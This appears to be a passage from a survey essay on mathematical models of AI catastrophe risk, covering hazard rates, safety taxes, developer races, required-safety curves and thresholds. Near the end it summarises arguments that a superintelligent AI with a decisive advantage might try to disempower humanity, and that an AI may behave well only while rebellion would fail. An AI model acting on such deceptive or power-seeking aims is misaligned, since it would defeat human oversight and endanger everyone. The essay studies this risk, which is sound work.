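
Better technology still directly raises the hazard, since α has not changed, but the hazard can fall because people spend so much more on safety as they get richer. With γ at 1.5, the value of the future levels off and the hazard becomes proportional to 1/√c, so it halves each time consumption quadruples. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so the hazard falls exponentially and H stays finite.

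Survival over an infinite future is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the value of the future grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow to stop H from growing without limit. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the utility at stake in consumption, so the planner chooses a constant hazard. With γ at 0.5 and the other parameters from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is 0.5 percent a year, and civilisation lasts another 200 years on average.

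Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a γ of 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, with α = 1, β = 2 and technology growing at 2 percent a year. Year zero can represent 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024, rises to nearly 0.2 percent around 2049 and then declines. The probability of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 percent. They chose the parameters partly to put the peak around 2049, so its date is not a forecast.

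The hazard declines very slowly. In the long run, the share of its potential that society consumes shrinks by 1.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving in about 170 years. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to an H of 0.43, of which only about 0.03 accrues before the hazard peaks. More than nine tenths of the danger therefore comes after the peak, over centuries to which the exponents have been extrapolated.

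Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the hazard in their model rises only while society sacrifices nothing for safety, which they find unappealing. In reality, people already spend something on it. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that work specifically on existential risk received about $100 million a year as of 2020, which they consider far too low as a measure of everything given up for safety. A different curve near x = 1 would let the hazard and the spending rise together without changing the long-run results.

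In their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that progress can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner, as well as by making society willing to pay for safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, the safest growth rate can be finite if running experiments faster makes them disproportionately risky.

In the policy model, the hazard falls far enough only if β exceeds α, γ exceeds 1 and policy is good. The model therefore doesn't justify a conclusion as strong as 2PM's, which is that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely.

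### Equally reasonable equations with different results

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a richer society would pay more for safety. Their argument depends little on the choice of hazard equation, but equally reasonable equations can give opposite answers about whether the extra spending is enough to prevent catastrophe.

The exponents might change over time. Today's safety technologies may be weak compared with future ones, so that ε is well above β now but below it later. Advanced AI that reliably does what people intend could cause this change by making safety work much more effective.

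Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and both stocks grow at 2 percent a year. For the first 50 years ε exceeds β by one, so the hazard rate rises to 0.27 percent. After that β exceeds ε by one, so the hazard rate falls by 2 percent a year. H over all future time is 0.22, which makes the probability of catastrophe 20 percent. An economist who measured the exponents perfectly during the first 50 years and treated them as constant would calculate a probability of 100 percent.

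A constant-exponent model can also be too optimistic. If β exceeds ε today but a later technology is much harder to protect against, the model would wrongly predict eventual safety. Even a long record of hazard rates would not rule this out, because it would cover only technologies that already exist.

Society can also influence the exponents. People might switch to safer goods without consuming less. For instance, a country that replaces autonomous AI agents with narrow tools may get much of the same output with less danger. In a model with one consumption stock, this switch would look like a fall in ε, but the equation has no variable for that choice. Catastrophe could then look inevitable even when society had a way to avoid it.

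A power law may also exaggerate how fast danger grows. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, includes two curves that grow more slowly, one logarithmic and one with a ceiling.

If the hazard is proportional to ln c, its elasticity is 1/ln c, which shrinks as consumption grows. It is 0.43 when c is 10 and 0.07 when c is a million. Between those two levels the hazard rises only sixfold, whereas a power law with an exponent of one would raise it 100,000-fold. Their curve with a ceiling is

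λ = m̄ · (1 − e^(−ζ(c − 1)))

where m̄ is the ceiling and ζ (zeta) sets how quickly the hazard approaches it. If ζ is 0.1, the hazard reaches 63 percent of the ceiling at c = 11 and 95 percent at c = 31. After that, further growth adds almost nothing to the hazard.

Neither curve makes survival likely by itself, because the hazard never falls. But both curves greatly reduce how strongly safety must reduce the hazard. If consumption and safety grow at the same steady rate, dividing the logarithmic hazard by S^β makes it eventually fall fast enough for H to be finite, for any β above zero. With a power law in the numerator, β would have to exceed ε. For example, if β is 0.5, ε is 1, and consumption and safety both start at one and grow at 2 percent a year, the logarithmic hazard peaks after 100 years, while the power-law hazard rises forever.

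Even with milder growth in the hazard, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger from AI that can do all economically valuable work, and might prefer not to build it if some risk of extinction remained. This result could change only if utility were unbounded, because the gains from enormous wealth could then outweigh the loss from extinction.

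In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, utility is unbounded and long-term survival is impossible when γ is 1 or less. The same preferences that lead their planner to choose enough safety would thus make a planner in Growiec and Prettner's model reluctant to gamble on AI at all. This is partly because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner takes the growth of technology as given and decides how safely to use it, while Growiec and Prettner's can decline the technology.

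All these planners act for society as a whole, which real governments and companies often don't. A planner for the whole world would never have built nuclear arsenals, because it would have had no rival to deter. Governments built them because each feared falling behind a rival, and that fear doesn't obviously fade as countries grow richer. AI developers face similar pressure, so they may choose far less safety than a planner would with the same hazard equation.

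### Developers who choose between winning and safety

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk depends only on the winner's safety, so capability has an exponent of zero. Capability affects the risk only through the developers' choices.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) sets out the model's equations. Each developer's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest performance wins. If one developer has a capability of 1 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, its performance is 0.3. A rival with a capability of 0.8 can win only by setting its safety level below 0.5. If the rival wins, the chance of disaster is above 50 percent, compared with 30 percent if the stronger developer wins.

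In their preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues object that losers can cause disasters too. They replace the winner's safety with a weighted average of everyone's. If the winner's safety is 0.7 and carries 80 percent of the weight, and the loser's is 0.4, overall safety is 0.64 and the chance of disaster is 36 percent. They find that, for plausible weights, shifting weight to the loser increases the danger. Losers tend to be weaker developers who take fewer precautions, and each developer has an incentive to leave the cost of safety to the other.

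In the model by Jensen and colleagues, capability directly affects the risk of disaster, because the odds of avoiding one fall as performance raised to the power θ (theta) rises. When disaster is unlikely, its probability is nearly proportional to performance^θ divided by safety output. So θ plays the same role as ε, and setting θ to zero would remove the direct effect of capability, as in Armstrong's model.

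The value of θ matters most when developers react to better safety research. Suppose a discovery doubles the productivity of that research. If developers change nothing else, the odds of avoiding disaster double, whatever θ is. But the extra safety may lead them to build something more powerful. To cancel the benefit, they would have to quadruple performance if θ is 0.5, double it if θ is 1, and raise it by 41 percent if θ is 2.

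More generally, suppose each 1 percent improvement in safety research leads developers to raise performance by r percent, with no change in the computing power they spend on safety. The improvement lowers the risk only if θ × r is below one. When r is 0.6, for example, better research lowers the risk if θ is 1 and raises it if θ is 2. If developers also move computing power out of safety, a smaller rise in performance undoes the gain. Whether safety research lowers the risk therefore depends on how developers respond as well as on θ, and the higher θ is, the less they can raise performance before the gain is lost.

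*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when such a response is likely. Two states race to deploy a risky technology, and each can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less well. Making the technology safer reduces the risk of any given version but also makes the powerful versions more tempting. This "risk compensation" can be strong enough to increase the total risk.

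In this model, safety improvements always lower the risk once the technology is safe enough, and that point comes sooner when the states are more hostile. Very hostile states may already be deploying the most dangerous version, so an improvement makes that version safer and can't lead them to switch to a riskier one. Mildly hostile states may have been holding back, and a modest improvement can persuade them to deploy a more dangerous version. Greater hostility itself never lowers the risk in the model, however.

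### When extra resources make a race safer

In Jensen and colleagues' formula, if developers always devote the same shares of computing power to safety and performance, doubling every budget has the same effect on the odds of catastrophe whether there are two competitors or twenty. If developers choose the shares themselves, the number of competitors can determine whether larger budgets help.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom" but delays that AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

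A firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive when the number of firms is below a critical level, zero at that level, and negative above it. Firms keep racing even when the payoff is negative. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

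Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that below the critical size, the extra resources can also lower the risk of doom once someone achieves AGI, because firms use them for safety as well as speed. They find that the extra resources raise that risk above the critical size.

A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race and increase it in a race between a few firms, even if it delayed AGI in both. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both capability and safety. A regulator following this advice would need to know whether the market was above or below the critical size, and that depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and how likely they think doom is.

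## A required level of safety that rises with capability

The risk functions so far calculate risk from the stocks of safety and capability. A regulator often starts instead with a risk limit that someone has already set, and must work out how much safety a system needs. The required safety level, R(C), is the safety stock that keeps risk within that limit at capability C.

On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, R(C) is a curve, and the state of AI development at any moment is a point. Risk is within the limit while the point is on or above the curve. Safety research moves the point up, and capability research moves it to the right. If R(C) = 5C, for example, a developer with a capability of 12 needs a safety stock of 60, so a stock of 50 is 10 units short.

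*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the same curve to find how much capability a given amount of safety allows. The toy model's safety range is the capability at which R(C) equals the developer's safety stock. In the example, the safety range is 10, and the developer's capability exceeds it. Carlsmith thinks the model works for any fixed standard of safety, such as a given probability of failure. He adds that someone who believes AI is safe by default might not draw a line at all.

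### Problems that stay solved and problems that come back

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles two ways of talking about AI safety by treating them as different shapes of the curve R(C). Some people talk about finding a solution to the alignment problem, after which spending on safety could stop. Others talk about paying a "safety tax", a share of resources that goes to safety forever.

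A "once-and-done" problem has a solution that people can keep applying with little effort. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials to protect much larger buildings than those the materials were first meant for. R(C) rises until someone finds the solution, then stays flat. An "ongoing" problem changes as the technology does. In computer security, each advance in the underlying infrastructure gives attackers new openings, so R(C) keeps rising.

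Cotton-Barratt thinks mixtures are common, and finds some of each kind even in his own examples. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them always reduces efficiency a little. Computer security requires continual work, but engineers can often fix a particular vulnerability for good. In a mixed case, R(C) rises steeply until the main problem is solved and more gently afterwards.

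### The safety tax and its peak

Cotton-Barratt measures safety (S) and capability (C) in the same unit of input, such as dollars or researcher-months. He defines each level of safety or capability as the total investment developers would expect to need to reach it. The ratio S/C is the safety tax, so a tax of 10 percent means spending $10 on safety for every $100 on capability. He plots the required level of safety against capability on logarithmic axes, where each constant tax is a 45-degree line, and then replots it with the tax on the vertical axis.

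This avoids the gap form's arbitrary exchange rate. But total spending on safety combines the one-time cost of research with the cost of applying safeguards to every system. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the curve therefore depends on how much research developers do and how much they apply safeguards.

The required tax, R(C)/C, can rise and fall even if R(C) only ever rises. An invented example shows how:

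| Total spent on capability | Required total for safety | Required tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

Developers who always paid a 10 percent tax would have more than enough safety at the start and just enough at the end. In the middle they would have $10 billion of safety but need $50 billion.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether people manage to keep up. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, but one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. He ranks suddenness next. In the table, developers must spend $49.9 billion on safety alongside the second $90 billion of capability, a 55 percent tax on the new spending. If capability jumped from the first row to the second overnight, almost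 all new work would have to go into safety for a while.

He ranks the duration of the peak third, because people may accept a high tax more readily if it is a one-off. He ranks the long-run level last, but it still matters because competitors will eventually have time to test any arrangement that costs them money.

His argument for a peak applies to dangerous technologies in general. A technology with no power needs almost no safety work. Once the technology is mature, no important discoveries remain about how to improve it or make it safe, and the tax settles at the level needed to run it safely. In between, developers must do new safety research as well as maintain safeguards, so the tax is probably highest there. He allows that there could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if safety research finishes before research on efficiency.

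For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which he tries to defend in a follow-up post. His general argument allows for this but implies only that the peak comes somewhere between powerless and mature technology. He also considers AI unusually dynamic, because particular advances in AI might change the available trade-offs between safety and capability.

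Any model that stops counting risk at a milestone is affected by when the required level of safety peaks. Gan stops counting when AI surpasses top human experts, which is about when the most demanding period begins if Cotton-Barratt is right. Stopping there assumes that developers could use AI labour to meet the later requirement.

A single curve represents safety as yes or no, so Cotton-Barratt also draws contours, one for each level of risk. Someone who expects a safety tax of 10 percent can follow the 10 percent line across the graph and read the risk from the contours it crosses. The contours lie close together when engineers understand a problem well and extra safety is mostly redundancy against accidents, and far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI.

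Suppose a problem has an even chance of needing 10 units of safety or 1,000, and that anything less than the true requirement leads to catastrophe. A risk limit of 50 percent requires 10 units, while any lower limit requires 1,000. If developers can tell after the first 10 units whether they have solved the problem, the contours move closer together. If they can't tell, meeting a limit below 50 percent means providing all 1,000 units, even when 10 would have been enough.

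### How fast safety has to grow

A developer on the curve stays on or above it only if safety rises at least as fast as the requirement. The requirement rises with the slope of the curve, R′(C), multiplied by the speed of capability growth, so the condition is

dS/dt ≥ R′(C) · dC/dt

Sienicki and Sienicki compare the two speeds directly and show that the gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. Their comparison matches the speed condition only when the slope is one. If each additional unit of capability requires three more units of safety, safety could grow as fast as capability and still fall behind the required level.

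If R(C) is proportional to C^θ, dividing both sides of the condition by the safety stock gives a rule about growth rates:

growth rate of S ≥ θ × growth rate of C

Here θ measures how steeply required safety rises with capability, and is not the θ in Jensen and colleagues' formula. With θ = 1.5, if capability grows 10 percent a year, safety must grow about 15 percent a year. Each doubling of capability requires 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much safety, and three doublings require about 23 times as much. If C and S are measured in the same units of investment, the required tax rises with capability when θ is above 1, stays constant when θ is 1, and falls when θ is below 1.

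For calendar-paced safety, the condition limits how fast capability can grow. Suppose the safety stock doubles every 18 months whatever happens to capability. With θ = 1.5, capability can then double no more often than every 27 months. If capability doubled every 9 months, safety would have to double every 6 months.

The limit on the speed of capability growth disappears if safety is capability-paced, meaning that developers gain b units of safety for each unit of capability. Then dS/dt is b · dC/dt, so dC/dt cancels from both sides of the condition, leaving b ≥ R′(C). A safety programme that fails this condition would fail it in a slow takeoff as well as in a fast one.

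Speed also stops mattering where R(C) is flat, even for calendar-paced safety. The slope there is zero, so a developer who has reached the required level can advance at any speed without falling below it. The length of a takeoff may therefore matter less than where on the curve the time goes. Suppose R(C) is zero up to C = 10, climbs evenly to 100 at C = 20, and is flat after that. Safety starts at zero and grows by 10 units a year. Both takeoffs in the table last 12 years:

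| | C from 0 to 10 | C from 10 to 20 | C from 20 to 40 | Time below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff A | 2 years | 8 years | 2 years | None |
| Takeoff B | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years | Year 2.5 to year 10 |

Takeoff A could cover its last stretch in an afternoon and stay within the limit. Takeoff B is slow on average but spends seven and a half years below the curve, because it moves quickly through the curve's only steep part.

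The speed condition applies to developers who have no safety to spare. A developer that already has 100 units at C = 10 could cross the steep part overnight. The AI Futures Project raises an objection to slowing AI by capping the share of computing power that goes to capability research. A constant cap adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, but the project wants that time later, when going too quickly is more dangerous. If safety knowledge carries over to stronger systems, the early time still helps by building up a surplus for the steep part. It helps less if the research has to be done on stronger systems.

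### Turning a risk limit into a requirement

For any risk function in which risk falls as S rises, a modeller can find the required safety level, R(C), by setting the risk equal to a chosen limit and solving for S. With a limit of 1 percent, the ratio form with k = 1 gives R(C) = 99C, and the gap form with k = 0.1 gives R(C) = C + 46. Doubling capability from 10 to 20 raises the required safety level from 990 to 1,980 in the ratio form, but only from 56 to 66 in the gap form.

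For the power law λ = λ₀ · C^ε / S^β, with λ̄ as the highest permitted hazard rate, the result is

R(C) = (λ₀/λ̄)^(1/β) · C^(ε/β)

So θ equals ε/β, and the speed condition is the earlier rule for keeping the hazard steady. A stricter limit raises the whole curve.

Gan's working paper derives a requirement in units of protection, Z. Let h be the unprotected hazard, the monthly hazard of operating a system of a given capability if nobody had done any safety research. Protection reduces it to h · e^(−Z). Keeping this at or below a permitted monthly hazard, c̄, requires

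Z ≥ ln(h/c̄)

When h is already below c̄, the system needs no protection.

In Gan's main scenario, the AI at the end of the takeoff has an unprotected hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the permitted hazard of 0.0492. The required protection is ln 57.3, or about 4.05 units. Each halving of the hazard takes 0.69 units, so the hazard must be halved 5.84 times. At the productivity of safety research that Gan assumes, a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety needs 2.94 months for each halving, so meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months.

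The lab cannot shorten this minimum by changing the order or speed of development, because it must produce the knowledge and cannot do so any faster. A real lab would need longer, because it could not put all its computing power into safety and still build the system. With its usual research effort, the lab would need about 47 months. After an 18-month takeoff at full speed, it would have only 1.55 units of protection, and operating the final system would carry about 12 times the permitted hazard.

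Gan applies the same formula at every capability level to get the full curve of required safety. With the scenario's numbers, the requirement is zero until capability reaches about 0.29 on the index from 0 to 1. It is about 1.4 at 0.5, 2.8 at 0.75 and 4.05 at 1. At full speed, the lab covers the second half of the index in 2.9 months, so the requirement rises by about 0.9 units a month. The fastest possible safety research adds 0.24 units a month, so a lab must have most of the protection before it starts this stretch at full speed.

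Gan proposes a policy for reaching the required level of safety. The lab spends up to a year on safety research alone, which adds 2.8 units at the assumed productivity, and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the schedule takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab can put the rest into safety.

In this model, R(C) depends on the pace of advance as well as on capability, because moving to a stronger system adds to the danger of operating the current one. At full pace the two dangers are equal, so the final requirement rises from 4.05 units to 4.74, enough to halve the combined danger. A lab that advanced very slowly near the end would need little more than 4.05.

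The required level of safety depends as much on the chosen limit, c̄, as on the danger. Halving c̄ raises the requirement by 0.69 units wherever the system needs protection, and adds 2.9 months to the minimum research time. Gan's limit is close to the AI Futures Project's example of three companies at 1 percent a month each. The project calls that enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Applying the aviation limit to every hour that Gan's final system operates would require about 15 units of protection and at least 64 months of research.

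A monthly limit also does not cap the total risk. A lab that stayed exactly at Gan's limit for 18 months would accumulate a hazard of 0.89, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. Over 30 months the chance would be 77 percent. To cap the total risk, the monthly limit would have to tighten as the takeoff gets longer.

### More than one kind of capability and safety

Cotton-Barratt doubts that either safety or capability is a single number. Different aspects of safety may matter at different times, and if developers switch to a new way of building AI, earlier safety work may become much less relevant. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an advance in AI need not improve every ability equally, and that a better model does not automatically gain wider permissions or more influence. Safeguards that evaluators approved for one configuration may need revision when a developer adds tools or memory.

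Carlsmith responds that the model extends to many dimensions, with developers trying to stay out of unsafe regions of "capability space". He also counts the opportunities that developers give their AIs as part of capability, so the same AI would lie further along the axis if it had access to a company's servers. A commenter on *AI for AI safety*, the essay in which Carlsmith develops these ideas, accepts a single scale of capability in a toy model but finds the safety range more dubious, because an AI's safety depends on many things besides its capability.

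If safety has several dimensions, developers have to meet a separate requirement for each. Suppose a system needs 5 units of protection against misuse by terrorists and 5 against the system escaping human control. A developer with 8 units of the first and 2 of the second has the required total of 10 but is 3 units short on the second.

AI companies have written separate requirements for separate dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which the company rewrote in February 2026. That policy defined a capability threshold as a level at which risk would rise meaningfully under existing safeguards, so that the company would need to upgrade them. R(C) was in effect a step function, rising at each threshold and flat in between. One threshold was for helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction,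 and another was for automating the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The evaluation found that only the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress had a fairly precise quantitative definition, and that Anthropic did not indicate how it would measure this.

The requirement may also differ between developers. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the most advanced systems might need a higher standard than other systems, and that the danger could depend on how far ahead those systems are. Carlsmith points out that each developer has its own capability frontier and safety range, so one careful company does not keep the world safe if a less careful one exceeds its own safety range.

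### Safety work that cannot start early

The speed condition lets developers build up safety in advance, but some safety work may be possible only after AI reaches a certain level. Cotton-Barratt lists this among the complications his curve leaves out, along with work that needs time for people to think or to learn new tools. If developers must study a system of capability 10 for two years before they can safely go further, a takeoff that passes through that level in a month breaks the requirement, regardless of their funding or how much safety research they had already done.

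In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough, given society's countermeasures, to disempower humanity. If the sweet spot runs from C = 10 to C = 12 and capability grows by one unit a year, developers have two years to use such systems for safety research. If capability grows ten times as fast, they have less than three months. The AI systems could make up for the lost time by doing safety research ten times as fast, but human oversight of their results might not speed up as much. Carlsmith is unsure whether humanity will be able to benefit from a sweet spot, especially for long.

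### A requirement that nobody can see

Carlsmith treats risk evaluation, the ability to locate the curve, as a separate factor from safety progress and restraint. He compares AI development to exploring a cave with patches of toxic slime on its walls. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, restraint is the ability to wait, and risk evaluation is a weak torch that helps the explorers see where the slime is.

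A developer can miss the requirement by misjudging its own position or the curve. The AI Futures Project wants companies to plan for a training run that produces a more capable system than expected. With θ = 1.5, a system 20 percent more capable than planned needs 31 percent more safety. An error in θ leads to a larger shortfall over time. If a developer believes θ is 1.5 when it is really 2, then after three doublings of capability it will have multiplied its safety stock by 23 instead of 64, and will have about a third of what it needs.

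A developer whose safety level is below the curve is taking more risk than the limit allows, but catastrophe is not certain, so the developer may be lucky for a long time and not discover the error. Outside assessors could estimate the requirement in advance, as the AI Futures Project proposes. But the project warns that companies would press the assessors to find their AIs safe, and that assessors who focus on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research. A developer would need to finish that research before reaching a steep part of the curve, and if the requirement rises in a sudden step, there may be no time to start it afterwards.

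## Thresholds: when risk jumps instead of sliding

The required level R(C) is the safety level at which risk equals a chosen limit, but it does not determine how much risk rises just below that level. If risk changes gradually, a developer with 95 percent of the required safety might run only slightly more risk than the limit allows. In a threshold form, risk jumps at R(C), so the same developer may be hardly better protected than one that did no safety work.

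### Three kinds of threshold

A completion threshold is a fixed amount of safety work that researchers must finish before anyone builds a critical system, such as the first superintelligence. If the threshold is 100 units, a developer that builds the system after 99 causes a catastrophe that one more unit would have prevented. Capability matters only because it determines when the system is built.

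A capability threshold is a level of C below which a catastrophe is impossible, however little safety work anyone has done. Adding one removes the absurd results that the gap and ratio forms give for very weak systems. Above the threshold, risk can follow any curve, including a smooth one. Some policy proposals also use thresholds. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting them for the automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources towards spreading existing AI or making further automation safer.

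A requirement is sharp when safety is nearly certain on one side of the curve R(C) and catastrophe is nearly certain on the other. Carlsmith's safety range is an example.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of safety and doubles its capability from 20 to 40. If the completion threshold is fixed at 100 units, the developer is still safe. If the requirement is sharp and rises with capability as R(C) = 5C, the developer now needs 200 units, and catastrophe is almost certain. If there is also a capability threshold at 50, the amount of safety doesn't matter yet, because the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

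### A threshold is a very steep curve

Putting R in place of C in the ratio form gives a curve that can be gentle or sharp, depending on the steepness, k:

P = 1 / (1 + (S/R)^k)

For three values of k, the risk is:

| Safety stock | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of R | 67% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% of R | 53% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| Equal to R | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 110% of R | 48% | 28% | Almost 0% |
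| Twice R | 33% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

A modeller who assumes a threshold is therefore assuming a very large k.

R is the safety stock that keeps the risk at 50 percent, which few regulators would accept. To cut the risk to 1 percent, developers need 99 times R if k is 1, but only 1.58 times R if k is 10 and 1.05 times R if k is 100. When the curve is steep, people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree on how much safety to require.

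### What a known threshold implies for delay

Suppose R is 100, developers have 85 units of safety, and research adds 10 units a year. They can postpone building a critical system of fixed capability for up to three years. The table shows the risk when they build it.

| Delay | Safety stock | k = 1 | k = 10 | Sharp threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| 1 year | 95 | 51% | 63% | 100% |
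| 2 years | 105 | 49% | 38% | 0% |
| 3 years | 115 | 47% | 20% | 0% |

With k = 1, each year of delay lowers the risk by two or three percentage points, so a three-year pause helps about three times as much as a one-year pause. With a sharp threshold, a pause lowers the risk only if it lasts long enough for safety to cross the threshold. If that takes two years, the first year alone has no effect on the risk, the second removes all of it, and a third adds no further benefit.

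At 85 units, a government that decided one year at a time would correctly calculate that one more year would not change the outcome, and it might give up on a two-year delay that would have worked. A compromise between no pause and a two-year pause would have the drawbacks of delay without the benefit.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

These conclusions depend on knowing that R is 100. Suppose instead that it could be anywhere between 10 and 1,000, with a log-uniform distribution. This means that equal ratios are equally likely: R has the same chance of lying between 10 and 20 as between 500 and 1,000. The chance that a safety stock of S falls short is then

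P = ln(1,000/S) / ln(100)

The risk is 100 percent at S = 10, 85 percent at 20, 70 percent at 40, 50 percent at 100 and zero at 1,000. Each doubling of S lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points, because ln 2 divided by ln 100 is 0.15. The true risk function still jumps from one to zero, but the estimated risk falls smoothly because the location of the jump is uncertain.

This reasoning comes from Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D, such that spending D resources solves it completely and spending less achieves nothing. His examples include economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody knows the difficulty of such problems even to the nearest factor of ten. He argues that someone this uncertain should spread their beliefs about D roughly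 evenly on a logarithmic scale, at least over the middle of the range. Work on the problem then has logarithmic returns, with every doubling of resources adding the same chance of success.

The range from 10 to 1,000 is too narrow for the case he has in mind. He suggests that under deep uncertainty, no tenfold range should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the answer, but here R has a 50 percent chance of lying between 10 and 100. To meet that limit, a log-uniform range would have to span a factor of more than 2,000, and each doubling would then remove at most 9 percentage points.

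When returns are logarithmic, early work reduces risk more than later work. If research adds 10 units of safety a year, raising safety from 10 to 20 removes 15 points of risk, while raising it from 100 to 110 removes 2. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for doing such work earlier, other things equal, partly because returns diminish and partly because more people will probably work on the risk later.

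He also considers a Pareto distribution, for someone who knows only that past work has not solved the problem. If the threshold is at least 10 and follows a Pareto distribution with shape parameter β, the risk is (10/S)^β, a power law in safety like those economists use for the hazard rate. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the remaining risk by 29 percent. Estimated risk can therefore fall gradually with safety even if safety work has no partial effect and either prevents catastrophe or doesn't.

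McAleese's straight line, which starts at 50 percent and falls by one point a year, has a similar interpretation. It matches the view of someone who believes there is a sharp threshold, sees a 50 percent chance that researchers have already crossed it, and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over the next 50 years.

The logarithmic rule fails if people know something about the limits of the range. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with one part that predictably takes 1,000 units and another of unknown difficulty. Doublings that leave the total below 1,000 units cannot finish the task. The problem might also be impossible. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* illustrates this with teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid. If there is only an 80 percent chance that a safe superintelligence is possible, each doubling in the example lowers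 the risk by 12 percentage points instead of 15, and the risk never falls below 20 percent.

The risk also depends on whether researchers would recognise success. If they reach 100 units and can see that they have not solved the problem, they can rule out every threshold below 100. The next doubling then has a 30 percent chance of success, twice the original figure. They can also wait to build anything until they succeed. But if they can find out whether the safety work is complete only by launching, they have to choose a safety stock and accept the risk.

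Uncertainty about a fixed threshold and chance at each launch can produce almost the same risk curve. Near its middle, the log-uniform example closely matches the smooth formula with R = 100 and k = 0.87, and both give a risk of about 35 percent at S = 200. But the total risk differs if developers launch ten systems of the same capability, each with 200 units of safety. If the 35 percent reflects uncertainty about one fixed threshold, surviving the first launch shows that the other nine are safe, so the total risk stays at 35 percent. If each launch carries an independent 35 percent risk, the total is about 99 percent.

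### The argument that alignment must work on the first critical try

The main reason to expect a threshold in AI risk is an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. It appears in his *AGI Ruin* (2022) and again in Yudkowsky (2026), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, restates part of it more formally. Together, their versions have these steps:

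1. At some point, developers will build an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", which means that it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans.
2. From then on, human survival depends on the AI not choosing to try.
3. If it does try, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and start again.
4. Developers can learn beforehand only from experiments that people survive, so they must learn from AIs that lack this advantage.
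5. Methods that work on those AIs may fail on the stronger one, because it is more capable and its situation is different.
6. Alignment methods therefore have to be good enough the first time they face these conditions, without a realistic test.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that ordinary science might solve alignment given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he worries that researchers will have neither.

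Yudkowsky uses examples from engineering to support his argument about the step from weaker to stronger AIs. NASA's $813 million Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the chemistry and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but they could not reproduce the whole journey on Earth. Yudkowsky expects the change from testable AIs to superintelligence to be much larger. An AI may also behave well because it can tell that rebellion would fail. Its behaviour then does not show what it would do if it could succeed, just as lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion.

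The argument combines a capability threshold, the decisive strategic advantage, with a completion threshold for the safety stock, the methods that must be ready by then. But an irreversible failure can still be unlikely. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since poison would leave no chance to learn, yet people drink because poison is so unlikely. The risk has a sharp threshold only if nearly adequate safety work gives almost no protection. The engineering examples make this plausible for some kinds of failure, but we cannot use them to determine the value of k for AI.

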